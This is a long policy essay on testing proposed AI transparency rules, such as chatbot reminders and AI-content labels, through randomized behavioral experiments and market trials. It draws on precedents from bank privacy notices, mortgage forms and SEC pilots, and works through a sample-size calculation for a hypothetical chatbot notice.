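# Testing proposed AI rules with behavioral experiments before adopting them

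## Which AI rules can be tested on people, and what a test measures

Some AI rules govern what people see, such as a label on a synthetic image, a notice at the start of a chat, or a screen that asks for consent. These rules work only if people notice the message and respond roughly as lawmakers expect. A behavioral pretest is an experiment, run before a government adopts a rule, that measures how people respond to what the rule would require. Researchers and officials disagree about whether regulators should run such tests on AI rules, and about how well the results predict people's responses once a rule is in force.

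New York's disclosure rule for AI companions (chatbots built for ongoing personal conversation) is a simple case. Since 5 November 2025, the effective date in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), companies that offer these chatbots there have had to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The official text, in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), requires a "clear and conspicuous" spoken or written notification at the beginning of an interaction, no more than once a day, and another at least every three hours while the interaction continues.

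Assemblymember Alex Bores defended the reminder by arguing that users know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as a person and grow attached, and that the reminder "interrupts that process" (BTPM, *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers*, 2025). That may be right, but nobody can tell without evidence from users whether someone three hours into a conversation reads the reminder or swipes it away, whether the tenth reminder has any effect, or whether a lonely person takes it as a useful correction or a small humiliation. The law also does not specify when one interaction ends and another begins, according to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*, so a user who leaves for twenty minutes may or may not restart the three hours.

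States differ on how often the reminders must appear and who must get them. By June 2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island had joined New York in requiring them every three hours for everyone. California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon required three-hour reminders only for minors, while Connecticut and Washington required them every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. California and Oregon also require a suggestion to take a break, but Washington does not, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*. Researchers could show users these different versions and compare them.

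### Rules that act through people's reactions

Five kinds of AI requirement depend on how people react to them: AI labels, chatbot notices, consent screens, explanations of decisions, and human review. The public's reaction hardly matters for many other rules, such as those that require a company to guard its model files against theft or give a regulator technical documentation. Engineers or auditors can check whether companies comply with these.

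An AI label is a visible mark telling people that someone made or altered content with AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required deployers, the people and bodies that use an AI system professionally, to label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Deepfakes are AI-made or altered images, audio or video that resemble something real and would falsely appear authentic. The disclosure must be clear and distinguishable by the time people first see or hear the content. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* comes with an optional EU icon in three variants. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that knowing the AI origin of content "will help" people take informed decisions, which is a prediction about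 behavior that could turn out to be wrong.

China's labeling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, distinguish explicit labels, which users can clearly perceive, from implicit ones in the file's data (*Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, 2025, AGORA translation). Platforms must check for the implicit label and word their own warning accordingly. They describe the content as AI-generated if the file data confirm it, say it "might be" AI-generated if only the uploader declares it, and call it "suspected" AI-generated content if they merely detect traces. A test could show whether readers distinguish between "might be" and "suspected."

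Some rules on chatbot notices apply only under conditions that can be tested on people. Under Article 50, the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) need not give notice if it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with an AI. California's SB 243 requires a notice if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it human. That law has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. A company can judge whether these conditions are met by imagining such a person or by asking several hundred users what they think they are talking to. Courts may still prefer the imagined person, because the reasonable person is a legal standard rather than an average of survey answers.

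AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) also contains the three-hour reminder for known minors. A successor law, signed on 10 September 2026 and reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes that provision. From July 2027, it requires companies to give children a notice and reinforce it "periodically", and to provide usage reminders and disclosures "reasonably calculated to be noticed and understood by a child". It also caps a child's continuous session at one hour unless a parent changes the setting, so a three-hour reminder would seldom appear. By January 2028, and every two years after that, companies must test their interfaces on representative samples of children and parents to make sure that people can find and use the safety features. The law therefore requires testing, but only after adoption and by the companies themselves.

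China's measures on human-like companion services, in effect since 15 July 2026, forbid providers from training models on sensitive personal information from users' chats without separate consent, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). An experiment can test whether people who tap "agree" know what they have agreed to. Experiments can also test how useful an explanation is. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 25 May 2018, entitles people who face certain fully automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A researcher can check whether rejected loan applicants who have read the explanation can name what counted against their application.

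A test of a human-review rule has to measure how the reviewer reacts. Article 50 exempts AI-written text from labeling if a person has reviewed it or an editor controls it, provided someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must deliberately examine the substance, and a spell-check does not count, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. To test such a rule, researchers plant errors in the text and count how many the reviewers catch.

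Some rules fall into both groups. Article 50 also requires providers to put machine-readable marks in AI output. Engineers can test whether a mark survives cropping or compression, but someone eventually has to read what the detection tool reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), under the code of practice a marking and detection solution counts as effective when people can access its results and understand what they mean.

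### How an experiment on a rule works

If New York's attorney general wanted to know whether the three-hour reminder reduces attachment, comparing company records of users who received the reminder with records of users who did not would be misleading. Only people who have talked to a chatbot for three hours receive it, and they are probably already the most attached users, so the reminder would look like a cause of attachment.

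Random assignment removes the problem because chance, not the user's habits, decides which version each person gets. The groups are then similar on average in age, loneliness, hours of use and everything else, including traits nobody measured, so any difference too large to be luck must come from the version. Each version is called an arm, and the arm that gets no treatment, or whatever people would have seen anyway, is the control group. A test of New York's interval against Washington's would need at least three arms: hourly reminders, reminders every three hours and no reminders.

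The effect a test measures depends on which arms the researcher compares. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, describes an experiment that randomly divided 152,634 users of a car-selling platform in Asia among seven arms between November 2024 and August 2025. The control group saw car pages with no summary of customer reviews. The other six arms saw a summary that gave either strengths and weaknesses or strengths alone, under a heading that said "AI-Generated", said "Human Editor-Generated" or named no source. Comparing an AI-labeled arm with the control group would mix the effect of the label with the effect of having a summary. Isolating the label's effect requires comparing the labeled summary with the same kind of summary unlabeled.

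This was a field experiment, a randomized test in the real setting that measures what people do there. In a survey experiment, people see the material in an online questionnaire and report their beliefs or intentions. Survey experiments are quick and cheap, need no company's permission, and can reveal what people believed, which a record of clicks cannot. But participants have agreed to look at the screen, so they pay more attention to the notice than they would in ordinary use, and nothing is at stake when they say what they would do. Field experiments avoid both problems but need a willing company and, where the outcome is rare, a very large number of people. On the car platform, arms of roughly 22,000 users produced between 38 and 110 sales each.

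Good experiments of either sort begin with preregistration, in which researchers file a dated record of their hypotheses, outcomes and planned analysis before they collect any data. The record matters because an experiment with many comparisons can easily produce a false success. A team that tests three wordings of a notice on six outcomes makes 18 comparisons with the control group. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a useless notice has a 5% chance of looking effective in any one of them. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false success would be 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. Outcomes measured on the same people are correlated, so the true figure is somewhat lower. Without a prior record, an agency attached to its draft or a company that wanted the rule dropped could report only the results that suited it. Preregistration also lets a regulator commit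 in advance to what would count as failure.

### From noticing to welfare

A notice can succeed or fail at several points between the screen and the good that lawmakers hope for. For a chatbot notice the chain looks like this:

| Link | What the researcher wants to know | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Did the user see or hear the notice? | Eye tracking, or asking afterwards what was on the screen |
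| Understanding | Can the user explain what it meant? | Comprehension questions |
| Belief | Does the user see the chatbot differently? | Ratings of how human or trustworthy it seems |
| Intention | Does the user plan to act differently? | Stated plans |
| Behavior | Does the user act differently? | Length of sessions, what the user confides |
| Welfare | Is the user better off? | Loneliness, sleep, money lost, over weeks or months |

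Losses along the chain compound. If 60% of users notice a warning, 70% of those understand it, half of those change their minds and 30% of those act on the change, the warning alters the behavior of about 6 users in 100. A study that measured only noticing would have found a 60% success rate.

An effect can also change direction between an early measure and a later one. On the car platform, adding the AI label to a balanced summary raised requests for a dealer consultation from 2.51% to 2.97% of shopper-car pairs, but sales fell from 70 to 38. If only consultations had been measured, the label would have looked good for business. The sales comparison rests on 108 purchases, so the size of the drop is uncertain, although the fall also appears in the statistical model that Choi and colleagues fitted. The label's effect also depended on the text beside it. When the summary listed only strengths,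 the label lowered consultations from 2.70% to 2.47% and left sales about level, at 87 against 85.

Choi and colleagues take the lost sales as a warning to regulators about the economic cost of labeling mandates. But they also suggest that shoppers took the listed weaknesses more seriously because they trusted the AI to have processed many reviews. If those weaknesses were real, the label cost the platform money but may have kept some people from buying a car they would have regretted, at an average price of about $62,000. The experiment did not follow the shoppers afterwards, so any conclusion about whether the label left them better or worse off is a guess.

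An effect also doesn't have to pass through every link. If Bores is right, New York's reminder works by breaking a mood, and users already know the fact it states. A test that asked people whether their companion was human would then find no difference between the arms, even if the reminder worked as its supporters hope. The same question would be sensible for the EU's chatbot notice, because the European Commission expects the notice to help people make informed decisions and calibrate their trust. Researchers therefore have to know what a rule is for before they can choose which outcome to measure, and lawmakers do not always make that easy. According to the Commission's guidelines, Article 50 is meant to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation and fraud, and to protect democratic processes and trust in society, which is more than any single experiment could measure.

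External validity is the extent to which a result holds for people, settings, times and versions other than those tested. A notice that changes the answers of adult volunteers who read it once may have no effect on a teenager who has seen it every evening for a year.

### Four positions

People who agree on all of this still disagree about what a regulator should do. Some would run a behavioral pretest on the proposed wording and adopt only what works. Others would try the rule on part of the market, in some regions or firms or inside a regulatory sandbox (a scheme in which companies try products under a regulator's supervision), because a questionnaire cannot show how companies will respond. Others would have the law set a performance standard, such as a share of users who must understand that they are talking to a machine, and leave the wording to the company. Still others would adopt the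 rule now and revise it later. They argue that people are already being harmed, that a pretest takes time, and that a rule in force produces evidence of its own.

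## The case for testing a requirement on people before adopting it

In June 2010, Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar and co-author of *Nudge*, was head of the White House office that reviews federal rules. He sent every department guidance on writing disclosure requirements, titled *Disclosure and Simplification as Regulatory Tools* (Sunstein, 2010). In it he warned against "merely technical disclosure", which makes information available "somewhere and in some form, regardless of its usefulness". He argued that readers are busy and that officials cannot always foresee how readers will react to something new, so he advised agencies to try out several versions of a notice before requiring one.

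Sunstein wrote that scientifically valid experiments were generally better than focus groups, and that randomized experiments could be especially valuable. An agency that did use a focus group should find out what people would do with the information, not which format they liked. Once the notice was in use, the agency should keep checking whether people noticed it, understood it, remembered it when they needed it and acted on it, without relying only on what they said. He expected some notices to lose their effect over time.

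Under the guidance, agencies should test "to the extent feasible, and when existing knowledge is inadequate", so an official short of time could skip the test and still comply. Sunstein also wanted agencies to decide what a disclosure was for, because a graphic image may suit a warning but not a neutral statement of fact. For an AI label, that decision determines whether a fall in viewers' trust counts as a success or a failure.

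Sunstein (2012), in *Regulation 2.0*, a talk at New York University, quoted *Moneyball*, a book about a baseball team that picked players by their statistics. In the passage, the old scouts admire a young player's build, while the team's general manager keeps asking whether he can hit. That August, shortly before leaving office, Sunstein told agencies to test the forms they ask the public to fill in. They could use focus groups, web experiments or in-person observation, according to RAPS's *Simpler, More User Friendly Forms Coming to FDA*. But when his office wanted more research on a fuel-efficiency label for tires, the Center for Progressive Reform's *Eye on OIRA* complained that the label could be held up for well over a year.

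Several governments have set up teams, often called nudge units, that run similar tests. The UK's Behavioural Insights Team, founded in 2010, is the best known. These teams typically send different versions of a letter or form to randomly chosen groups and keep the version that does best.

Supporters of testing argue that the officials and lawyers who draft a notice are poor judges of how other people will read it, because they already know what it means. They add that a test costs little compared with a mandate, and that a bad mandate is hard to withdraw because by the time anyone spots the fault, companies have built the wording into their software and trained their staff to use it. Two American projects tested these claims.

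### Bank privacy notices

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires US financial companies to send customers a clear notice of what personal information they share and how customers can stop some of the sharing. Regulators had published sample clauses to show how much detail was enough, and many companies used them. In 2004 the regulators hired a design firm, Kleimann Communication Group, to develop a better notice. The firm worked on a prototype for 16 months, holding two focus groups of 10 people and then testing drafts on 7, then 4, then 35 more people, with revisions at each step, according to andrewpatrick.ca's *Model privacy notice for US financial industry based on user research*. The new notice centered on a table that listed every reason a bank can have for sharing data, with columns showing whether the customer's bank shares for that reason and whether the customer can limit it.

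*Consumer Comprehension of Financial Privacy Notices* (Levy and Hastak 2008) analyzed the experiment that followed, in which interviewers questioned 1,032 adults in shopping malls in five US cities. Each person saw one of four notice styles, chosen at random: the firm's table, a prose version of it, a composite of the notices banks were then sending, or the regulators' sample clauses. Participants read notices from two of three invented banks (Mars, Mercury and Neptune), which differed in how much information they shared and how many ways of opting out they offered. The interviewer said to assume that both banks had the same products and interest rates, and asked which one the person would choose and why. After some factual questions, the interviewer swapped in the third bank and repeated the exercise.

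Levy and Hastak looked for people who chose the bank that shared less and gave a true reason for that choice. They also scored the factual answers on a scale from −2 (all wrong) to 2 (all correct), with "don't know" counting as zero.

| Notice style | Chose the bank that shares less, for a true reason (first pair) | Which bank lets you limit sharing? (score) | Which bank shares more once you have opted out? (score) |
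|---|---|---|---|
| Design firm's table | 40.6% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Same content in prose | 21.1% | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Banks' existing notices | 12.0% | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Regulators' sample clauses | 25.9% | 0.9 | −0.5 |

The first column supports the claim that drafters misjudge readers. The regulators offered their sample clauses as a model, but only a quarter of the people who read them could give a sound reason for choosing the more private bank. Putting the content in a table instead of a bulleted list nearly doubled that share, which few drafters would have predicted. Even with the best notice, slightly more people gave a wrong answer than a right one to the hardest question, which was about sharing after an opt-out.

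Levy and Hastak also asked people how easy the notices were to read, compare and search, and the ratings did not differ by style. People who read the banks' existing notices were as satisfied as people who read the table, although they were less than a third as likely to give a true reason for choosing the more private bank. A regulator who had asked only for opinions would have had no reason to change the existing notices.

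People who had seen the table did badly on one question. When asked which bank let them limit sharing, they often named Mars, which offered no opt-out because it shared little. Levy and Hastak suspected that the question was as much to blame as the notice, because "limit or opt out" could mean stopping a bank's sharing later or picking a bank that shares less now, and the new notices never used the term "opt-out" in their main text. People who had seen the table were also worse at finding out how to contact the bank than readers of the sample clauses, which were less than half as long.

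The regulators responded by cutting the notice to a single sheet and moving the opt-out instructions to the first page. They had run a large experiment on the earlier version, but the version they went on to recommend was checked with only seven people. Kleimann Communication Group's *Financial Privacy Notice* (2009) describes this check, which consisted of four rounds of interviews. Interviews like these are a good way to find a confusing heading, and the firm did change the layout because of them. But the stated aim was to confirm that people still understood the notice as well as before, and the interviews are weak evidence of that. If one reader in five misread the new sheet, the chance that none of the seven would do so is 0.8⁷, or about 21%.

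### The mortgage forms

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had the same problem a few years later, with more at stake for the reader. The Dodd-Frank Act required the new agency to merge the overlapping forms that borrowers receive when they apply for a mortgage and when they close on the loan. CFPB staff and Kleimann Communication Group held ten rounds of interviews with consumers and people in the industry. They also posted drafts online and received more than 27,000 comments, according to the CFPB's *Know Before You Owe*. In July 2012 the agency proposed two forms, a Loan Estimate and a Closing Disclosure, and ran the experiment before issuing the final rule.

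Kleimann Communication Group's *Know Before You Owe* (2013) reports a study in which 858 people in 20 places across the country attended supervised sessions of about an hour in May and June 2013. About half worked with the old forms and half with the new ones. The loans were fixed-rate or adjustable-rate, and simple or complicated. Roughly half of the participants had taken out or refinanced a mortgage in the previous five years. The analysts could therefore check whether the new forms helped only people who already knew what to look for, or only with easy loans.

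People with the new forms answered 76.2% of 39 questions correctly, against 59.3% with the old ones. The advantage was between 13.8 and 17.8 percentage points in every subgroup, so beginners and experienced borrowers gained about equally. It was largest on the topics where people did worst with the old forms. Correct answers rose from 44.4% to 79.6% on questions about the loan amount, but only from 81.9% to 86.6% on interest rates, where people already did well.

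The old forms did significantly better on just one question, about closing costs. CFPB staff looked at why people had answered it wrongly, changed the form, and tested the change in another round of interviews before issuing the final rule in November 2013. This is the strongest practical argument in the project for testing a draft before adopting it. After adoption, the same change would have meant amending a federal rule and asking every lender to reprogram its systems.

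The design firm acknowledged that a quiet room without distractions is unlike where most people read mortgage papers. Later evidence on the forms is mixed. The rule took effect in October 2015, and the CFPB had to review it within five years. *Integrated Mortgage Disclosures Under the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act* (2020), the CFPB's report on that review, includes results from a national survey. People who took out mortgages after the change were more likely than earlier borrowers to say that the forms were easy to understand. They were also more likely to have applied to more than one lender, although most still applied to only one, and less likely to have shopped around for a closing agent. Loan officers, however, said the new forms were harder for consumers. This evidence is inconclusive because the borrowers were not randomly assigned and the loan officers were volunteers recalling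 events from at least four years earlier.

The review is more useful on cost. The median lender reported spending about $146 per mortgage originated in 2015 to put the rule in place, mostly on computer systems, policies and training, and the median closing company reported about $39 per closing. These figures were close to the CFPB's forecasts. But closing companies also reported a continuing cost of about $100 per closing, which the agency had expected to be negligible. The experiment could not have caught that error, since it measured how borrowers read the forms and not what companies had to do to produce them. Still, the price of a test looks small next to these costs, because a session with 858 people happens only once and the cost of a rule recurs with every mortgage.

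### The EU's AI icons

The European Commission has since applied the method to AI labels. Article 50 of the AI Act does not prescribe a symbol or wording for them. The experts who drafted the code of practice on labeling proposed a common icon. In their first draft, which an Italian banking-law site posted as *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza nei contenuti generati* (2025), they asked for comments on the icon and for academic studies of how well citizens recognize AI content.

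Miotto and Helberger, researchers in Rotterdam and Amsterdam, replied that the drafters should test the icon and its message on users before deployment. They cited studies in which people overlooked warning labels or interpreted them differently after small design changes. They also warned that a plain "AI-generated" tag could lead people to think AI had made the whole item when it had only helped.

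In Annex 1 of the final code, published in June 2026, the European Commission reports tests of various icon designs in several member states. The testers measured trust, whether content seemed authentic, and whether people noticed, recognized and understood the icon. People easily noticed all the designs, but versions with a clear word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity. Participants also said that explicit text left less doubt about the nature of the content. Because of these results, the code has one icon reading "AI + GENERATED" for wholly AI-made material and another reading "AI + MODIFIED" for partly altered material. A third, basic icon lets publishers add their own text or a link to more information. The distinction between generated and modified also partly addresses the concern that Miotto and Helberger had raised.

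This pretest changed a government's design before the public saw it, but outsiders cannot yet judge how good the test was. Annex 1 has no sample sizes, no list of countries and no figure for the advantage of adding text. It is also unclear whether the testers assigned designs at random, or whether any participants saw the same content without an icon. The participants' remarks about ambiguity are opinions, and the bank-notice experiment showed how little opinions can reveal about understanding. According to PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline*, the Commission also says that results improved on all measures when text accompanied the basic icon. If that includes trust, readers need to know what participants trusted, because a label that made people trust a deepfake more would hardly be an improvement.

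The Commission promised in the annex to publish the findings and methodology, but had apparently not done so by early December 2026. Its *Three studies on technical solutions to mark and detect AI-generated content* (2026) are about marking and detection technology. Anja Bechmann, who chaired the group that drafted the labeling rules, has since written *Transparency of AI-Generated Content when AI is the Norm* with nine co-authors, two of whom were her vice-chairs. It is unlikely to contain the Commission's full results, because *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), an audit of AI labels on four social media platforms, cites it as a policy brief from Denmark's national center for AI in society.

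EU lawmakers had settled the labeling duty in 2024, before the icons were tested. The icons are optional but labeling is mandatory, according to CADE Project's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*. Even if the testers had found that every icon left people as easily fooled as before, deployers would still have had to label deepfakes from August 2026.

The American experiments had the same limit. Congress had already decided that banks and lenders must disclose, and every participant received a disclosure of some kind. These precedents are good evidence that testing helps a regulator choose between versions of a notice, but they provide much less evidence about whether a notice is worth requiring at all. A regulator testing that question needs a group that sees whatever people would see without the rule, and has to be willing to drop the requirement if the groups have similar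 results.

### A worked design for a chatbot notice

Suppose a regulator is considering requiring every customer-service chatbot to open with the sentence "You are chatting with an AI system, not a person." Many companies already use their own wording, perhaps a first name and the words "virtual assistant". The regulator wants to know whether the required sentence would help more people understand that they are talking to an AI than the companies' own wording does.

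The experiment could have three arms. In one, the chat opens as it does today. In another, the draft sentence appears above the chat window. In the third, the chatbot sends that sentence as its first message, because placement may matter as much as wording. All participants get the same task, such as disputing a charge on a bank card, and aren't told beforehand that the study is about notices. Because one arm keeps today's opening, the experiment tests the requirement itself as well as its wording.

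The regulator then picks one main outcome. Here it could be the answer to a single question, "Who wrote the replies you received?", asked after the chat has closed and the notice is off the screen. The options are "a person", "a computer program", "a person using a program" and "don't know", and only "a computer program" counts as correct. In the bank experiment, people could see the notices as they answered, so their answers showed whether they could find the information but not whether they had taken it in.

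The regulator next chooses the smallest effect that would justify the rule, a policy judgment that statistics cannot settle. Suppose about half of users would answer correctly today, and the regulator decides that a rise to 55% would be enough. For a service with a million users, that means 50,000 more people would know they are talking to a machine. A regulator who expects the rule to be expensive for companies might require a larger increase.

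That choice largely determines the size of the experiment. The number of people needed in each arm is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share of people who understand under today's opening, 0.50, and p₂ is the share who understand under the new notice, 0.55. We set z₁ to 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level and z₂ to 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is that large. The first bracket squared is about 7.85, the second bracket is 0.4975, and the difference squared is 0.0025, which gives about 1,560 people per arm, or some 4,700 for all three.

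Halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample needed, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a ten-point rise would take only about 385 people per arm, while a two-point rise would take about 9,800. The CFPB's groups of roughly 430 were large enough because the new forms improved scores by 17 points. On a single yes-or-no question, groups of that size would detect a five-point rise only about 31% of the time. AI notices are usually a line of text rather than a redesigned set of loan papers, so regulators should expect smaller effects and plan larger experiments.

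The calculation covers only the comparison between the sentence above the window and today's opening. If the regulator would adopt either new version, there are two chances of a false success. The simplest correction is to halve the significance level for each comparison, which raises the required sample to about 1,890 people per arm.

Researchers compare everyone by the arm they were assigned to, including people who never looked at the notice. People who ignore notices differ from people who read them, so leaving out those who ignored it would undo the random assignment. It would also hide one of the failures the test is meant to find, a notice that users ignore. The researchers then report the difference between the arms with a 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. With 1,560 people per arm, that range extends about 3.5 percentage points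 on either side of the result.

Before anyone collects data, the regulator publishes what each result will lead to. One workable rule is to adopt the sentence if the whole interval lies above zero, which requires an observed rise of more than about 3.5 points. The regulator drops it if the whole interval lies below five, which happens when the observed rise is under about 1.5 points. Anything in between calls for a larger test or an open admission that the evidence is unclear. The chances of each decision depend on how well the notice really works:

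| True rise in understanding | Adopt | Undecided | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 17.5% | 80% |
| 2.5 points | 29% | 42% | 29% |
| 5 points | 80% | 17.5% | 2.5% |

Under this rule, a regulator is as unlikely to adopt a useless notice as to drop one that works. The result is often inconclusive for a notice with half the desired effect, which is reasonable because officials would disagree about such a notice anyway. A regulator who wanted near certainty that the rise was at least five points would have to observe a rise of about 8.5 points, and would reject many useful notices.

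The plan should also name an outcome that must not get worse. In the bank experiment, the best notice overall was among the worst at helping people find out how to opt out. For the chatbot, the regulator could require that users still be able to find the route to a human agent, and refuse to adopt the sentence if the data don't rule out a drop of more than five percentage points in the share who can find it.

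If an online panel charged $5 per participant, the three arms of 1,560 people each would cost about $23,400, plus the researchers' time and the work of building a realistic chat. The median lender reported to the CFPB that the new forms cost $146 per mortgage to put in place, so $23,400 would cover the forms for roughly 160 loans.

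## The case for trying a rule on part of the market first

A regulator can use an online panel to learn whether people understand a notice at the top of a chat window. A panel is much less useful for predicting how a bank will rebuild its chatbot once the notice is compulsory, whether annoyed customers will phone instead, or how daily users will respond to the notice after several months. Some legal scholars therefore want governments to apply a provisional rule to part of the market and measure the effects before extending it.

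In *Randomizing Law* (2011), the American law professors Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin made the fullest argument for trying a rule on part of the market first. They compared ordinary policy evaluation to a drug study in which patients choose between the medicine and the placebo. States that pass a law differ from states that don't, and the differences that led them to pass it may also explain what happens next. If teenagers in Washington, with its hourly reminders, were less attached to their chatbots than teenagers in Oregon, the reminders might be the reason, but so might the schools, the parents or the rest of the law.

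The professors propose that governments randomly assign people, companies or places to different legal rules. They would also require less evidence for a trial than for a permanent rule. A trial affects only some people for a limited time, so a mistake does less harm, and the results stay useful as long as conditions remain roughly the same.

### Testing the rule or testing the product

Brookings' *Experimenting with experimentation*, which accompanies model bills for technology trials, distinguishes policy experiments from regulatory sandboxes. In a policy experiment, the government tries out a new regulation for a fixed period in a controlled setting, whereas a sandbox lets a company try out a new product.

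A regulator who holds a rule fixed and watches a company work under it learns about the company's product, and perhaps about passages of the rule that nobody can follow. To judge the rule itself, the regulator needs a control group and random assignment. Most schemes that governments call experimental have no control group, and very few of those that have one use random assignment.

Sofia Ranchordas applied similar standards to AI in *Experimental Regulations for AI*. According to SciencePod's summary of the article, also titled *Experimental regulations for ai*, an experimental regulation should in theory apply only to a representative sample and have clear objectives against which regulators can judge the results, either periodically or at the end. A sandbox that admits a handful of applicants does not cover a representative sample.

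### Laws limited in time or place

A legislature can give a law an expiry date or apply it only in some places. An expiry date forces lawmakers to review the law, but if the law covers everyone until then, they can compare conditions under it only with those in the years before. A local law at least allows comparison with other places. But governments seldom choose the places at random, as Abramowicz and colleagues pointed out about the regional "demonstration projects" common in the United States.

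Their best example of a trial that avoided these faults comes from the stock market. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted to know whether to keep its price restrictions on short selling, the sale of borrowed shares by traders who expect the price to fall. Critics thought the restrictions made prices less accurate, and defenders thought they prevented manipulation. Rather than ask for volunteers, SEC staff sorted the stocks in the Russell 3000 index by exchange, then by trading volume, and exempted every third one. Although this selection was not strictly random, it worked like a lottery because a stock's place in a sequence of three has nothing to do with how it responds to the rule.

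The two groups of stocks traded under different rules from May 2005 to August 2007. Short selling was about 8% lower under the restrictions, while the gap between buying and selling prices was the same in both groups. Abramowicz and colleagues noted that a trial in calm markets could not show whether the restrictions would steady prices in a crash, so their defenders still had an argument. The SEC repealed the restrictions in 2007. In 2010, after the 2008 crash, it adopted a narrower version that applies only when a stock has fallen 10% in a day.

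An AI notice would be harder to test this way. The SEC had about 3,000 stocks to divide, but a regulator who wants to see how companies respond to a reminder rule has to assign whole companies, and there may be only half a dozen large makers of companion chatbots. There are 20 ways to pick three companies out of six. Even if all three companies that had to show reminders did better than the three that did not, a split that extreme, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in ten. The trial could never reach the usual 5% threshold, however many users the companies had. With eight companies, there are 70 ways to pick four, and the chance falls to 2 in 70, or about 3%.

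Assigning users instead of companies solves this problem, because each company would show the reminder to a random half of its users and the sample would run to millions. But both halves would use a product from the same company, so the trial would show how users react to the reminder but not whether the company made its chatbot clingier to compensate. Abramowicz and colleagues advise choosing the smallest unit for which people under the new rule barely affect those outside it. That is probably the user for a reminder, but for a costly rule it may be the company or even the whole industry, because companies exempt from the rule can take customers from those that must follow it.

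Companies may also respond differently to a temporary rule than to a permanent one. The professors gave the example of companies that had built expensive accounting controls to comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law against corporate fraud. If regulators lifted the requirement for a year, few companies would dismantle controls that they might soon have to rebuild, so the professors wanted any such trial to run for several years. A chatbot company facing a one-year reminder rule might likewise put up a crude banner and wait for the year to end. It might even want the rule to look bad, since its own conduct would help decide whether the rule became permanent. The professors thought this danger was small when many companies take part, but that reasoning does not apply to a market of six.

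Legislators could still write into the statute, in advance, which result will extend the rule and which will end it. The professors call this a self-executing experiment. Politicians who disagree about whether reminders work could then all vote for the trial, each expecting the result to support their view. The professors also suggested that US agencies publish a "randomization impact statement" with every new rule, explaining what experiment they ran or why they ran none. Acceptable reasons for running none would be an urgent need for the rule, overwhelming evidence, or the impossibility of an informative test.

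### Waivers for company trials

Under section 1032(e) of the Dodd-Frank Act, the CFPB can let a company replace a required disclosure with its own in a trial that is "limited in time and scope", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB finalizes product sandbox proposal and changes to trial disclosure* (2019). Under a policy it first adopted in 2013, the CFPB treats the company's version as lawful for an agreed testing period.

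In this kind of trial, real customers with their own money at stake see different disclosures. A lender could give the official form to a random half of its applicants and its own form to the rest, then count how many in each group shopped around or later fell behind on payments. Under the original plan, as F&I and Showroom described it, companies would share their results and the agency would use them to improve its rules and model forms.

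The known results are modest. The CFPB's *Policy to Encourage Trial Disclosure Programs* (2019) reissued the policy under the name Disclosure Sandbox. The agency then approved a waiver template for one kind of construction loan at the request of an association of community banks. Banking Exchange's *CFPB Approves First Step for Mortgage Disclosures Project* describes that approval as the first step in a pilot. The association reasonably wanted to make such loans more widely available, but a regulator who relies on companies to propose trials will mostly get answers to the companies' questions.

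A company also has little reason to find out that its customers need a longer warning. It would have to pay to run two forms side by side, hand its data to the regulator, and share any benefit with competitors if the better form became the standard. According to LexBlog, when the CFPB revised its policy, it moved to require testing data from companies and suggested two years as a normal trial. It also moved to delete references to refusing trials that would weaken consumers' understanding, no matter how much money they saved. An AI regulator that copied that deletion could approve a trial of a label because it was cheaper to display, even if fewer people understood it.

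Volunteers also pose a statistical problem. Companies that ask to try a disclosure are probably better at writing disclosures than companies that don't, so a form that works for them may fail elsewhere. Randomizing among the volunteers gives a fair estimate of how the form works for companies like them, but, as Abramowicz and colleagues explain, it doesn't show what would happen if every company had to use it. They propose either making participation compulsory, as in the SEC's trial, or randomizing every company that doesn't opt out, which keeps companies that never respond in the sample.

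### Sandboxes and real-world testing under the AI Act

Article 57 of the AI Act requires each EU member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox. In August 2025, a year before the original deadline, only Spain had one running, and it has hosted 12 high-risk systems. Five states were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had reported no plans, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). EU lawmakers adopted an amending regulation on 8 July 2026 that took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS. It moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

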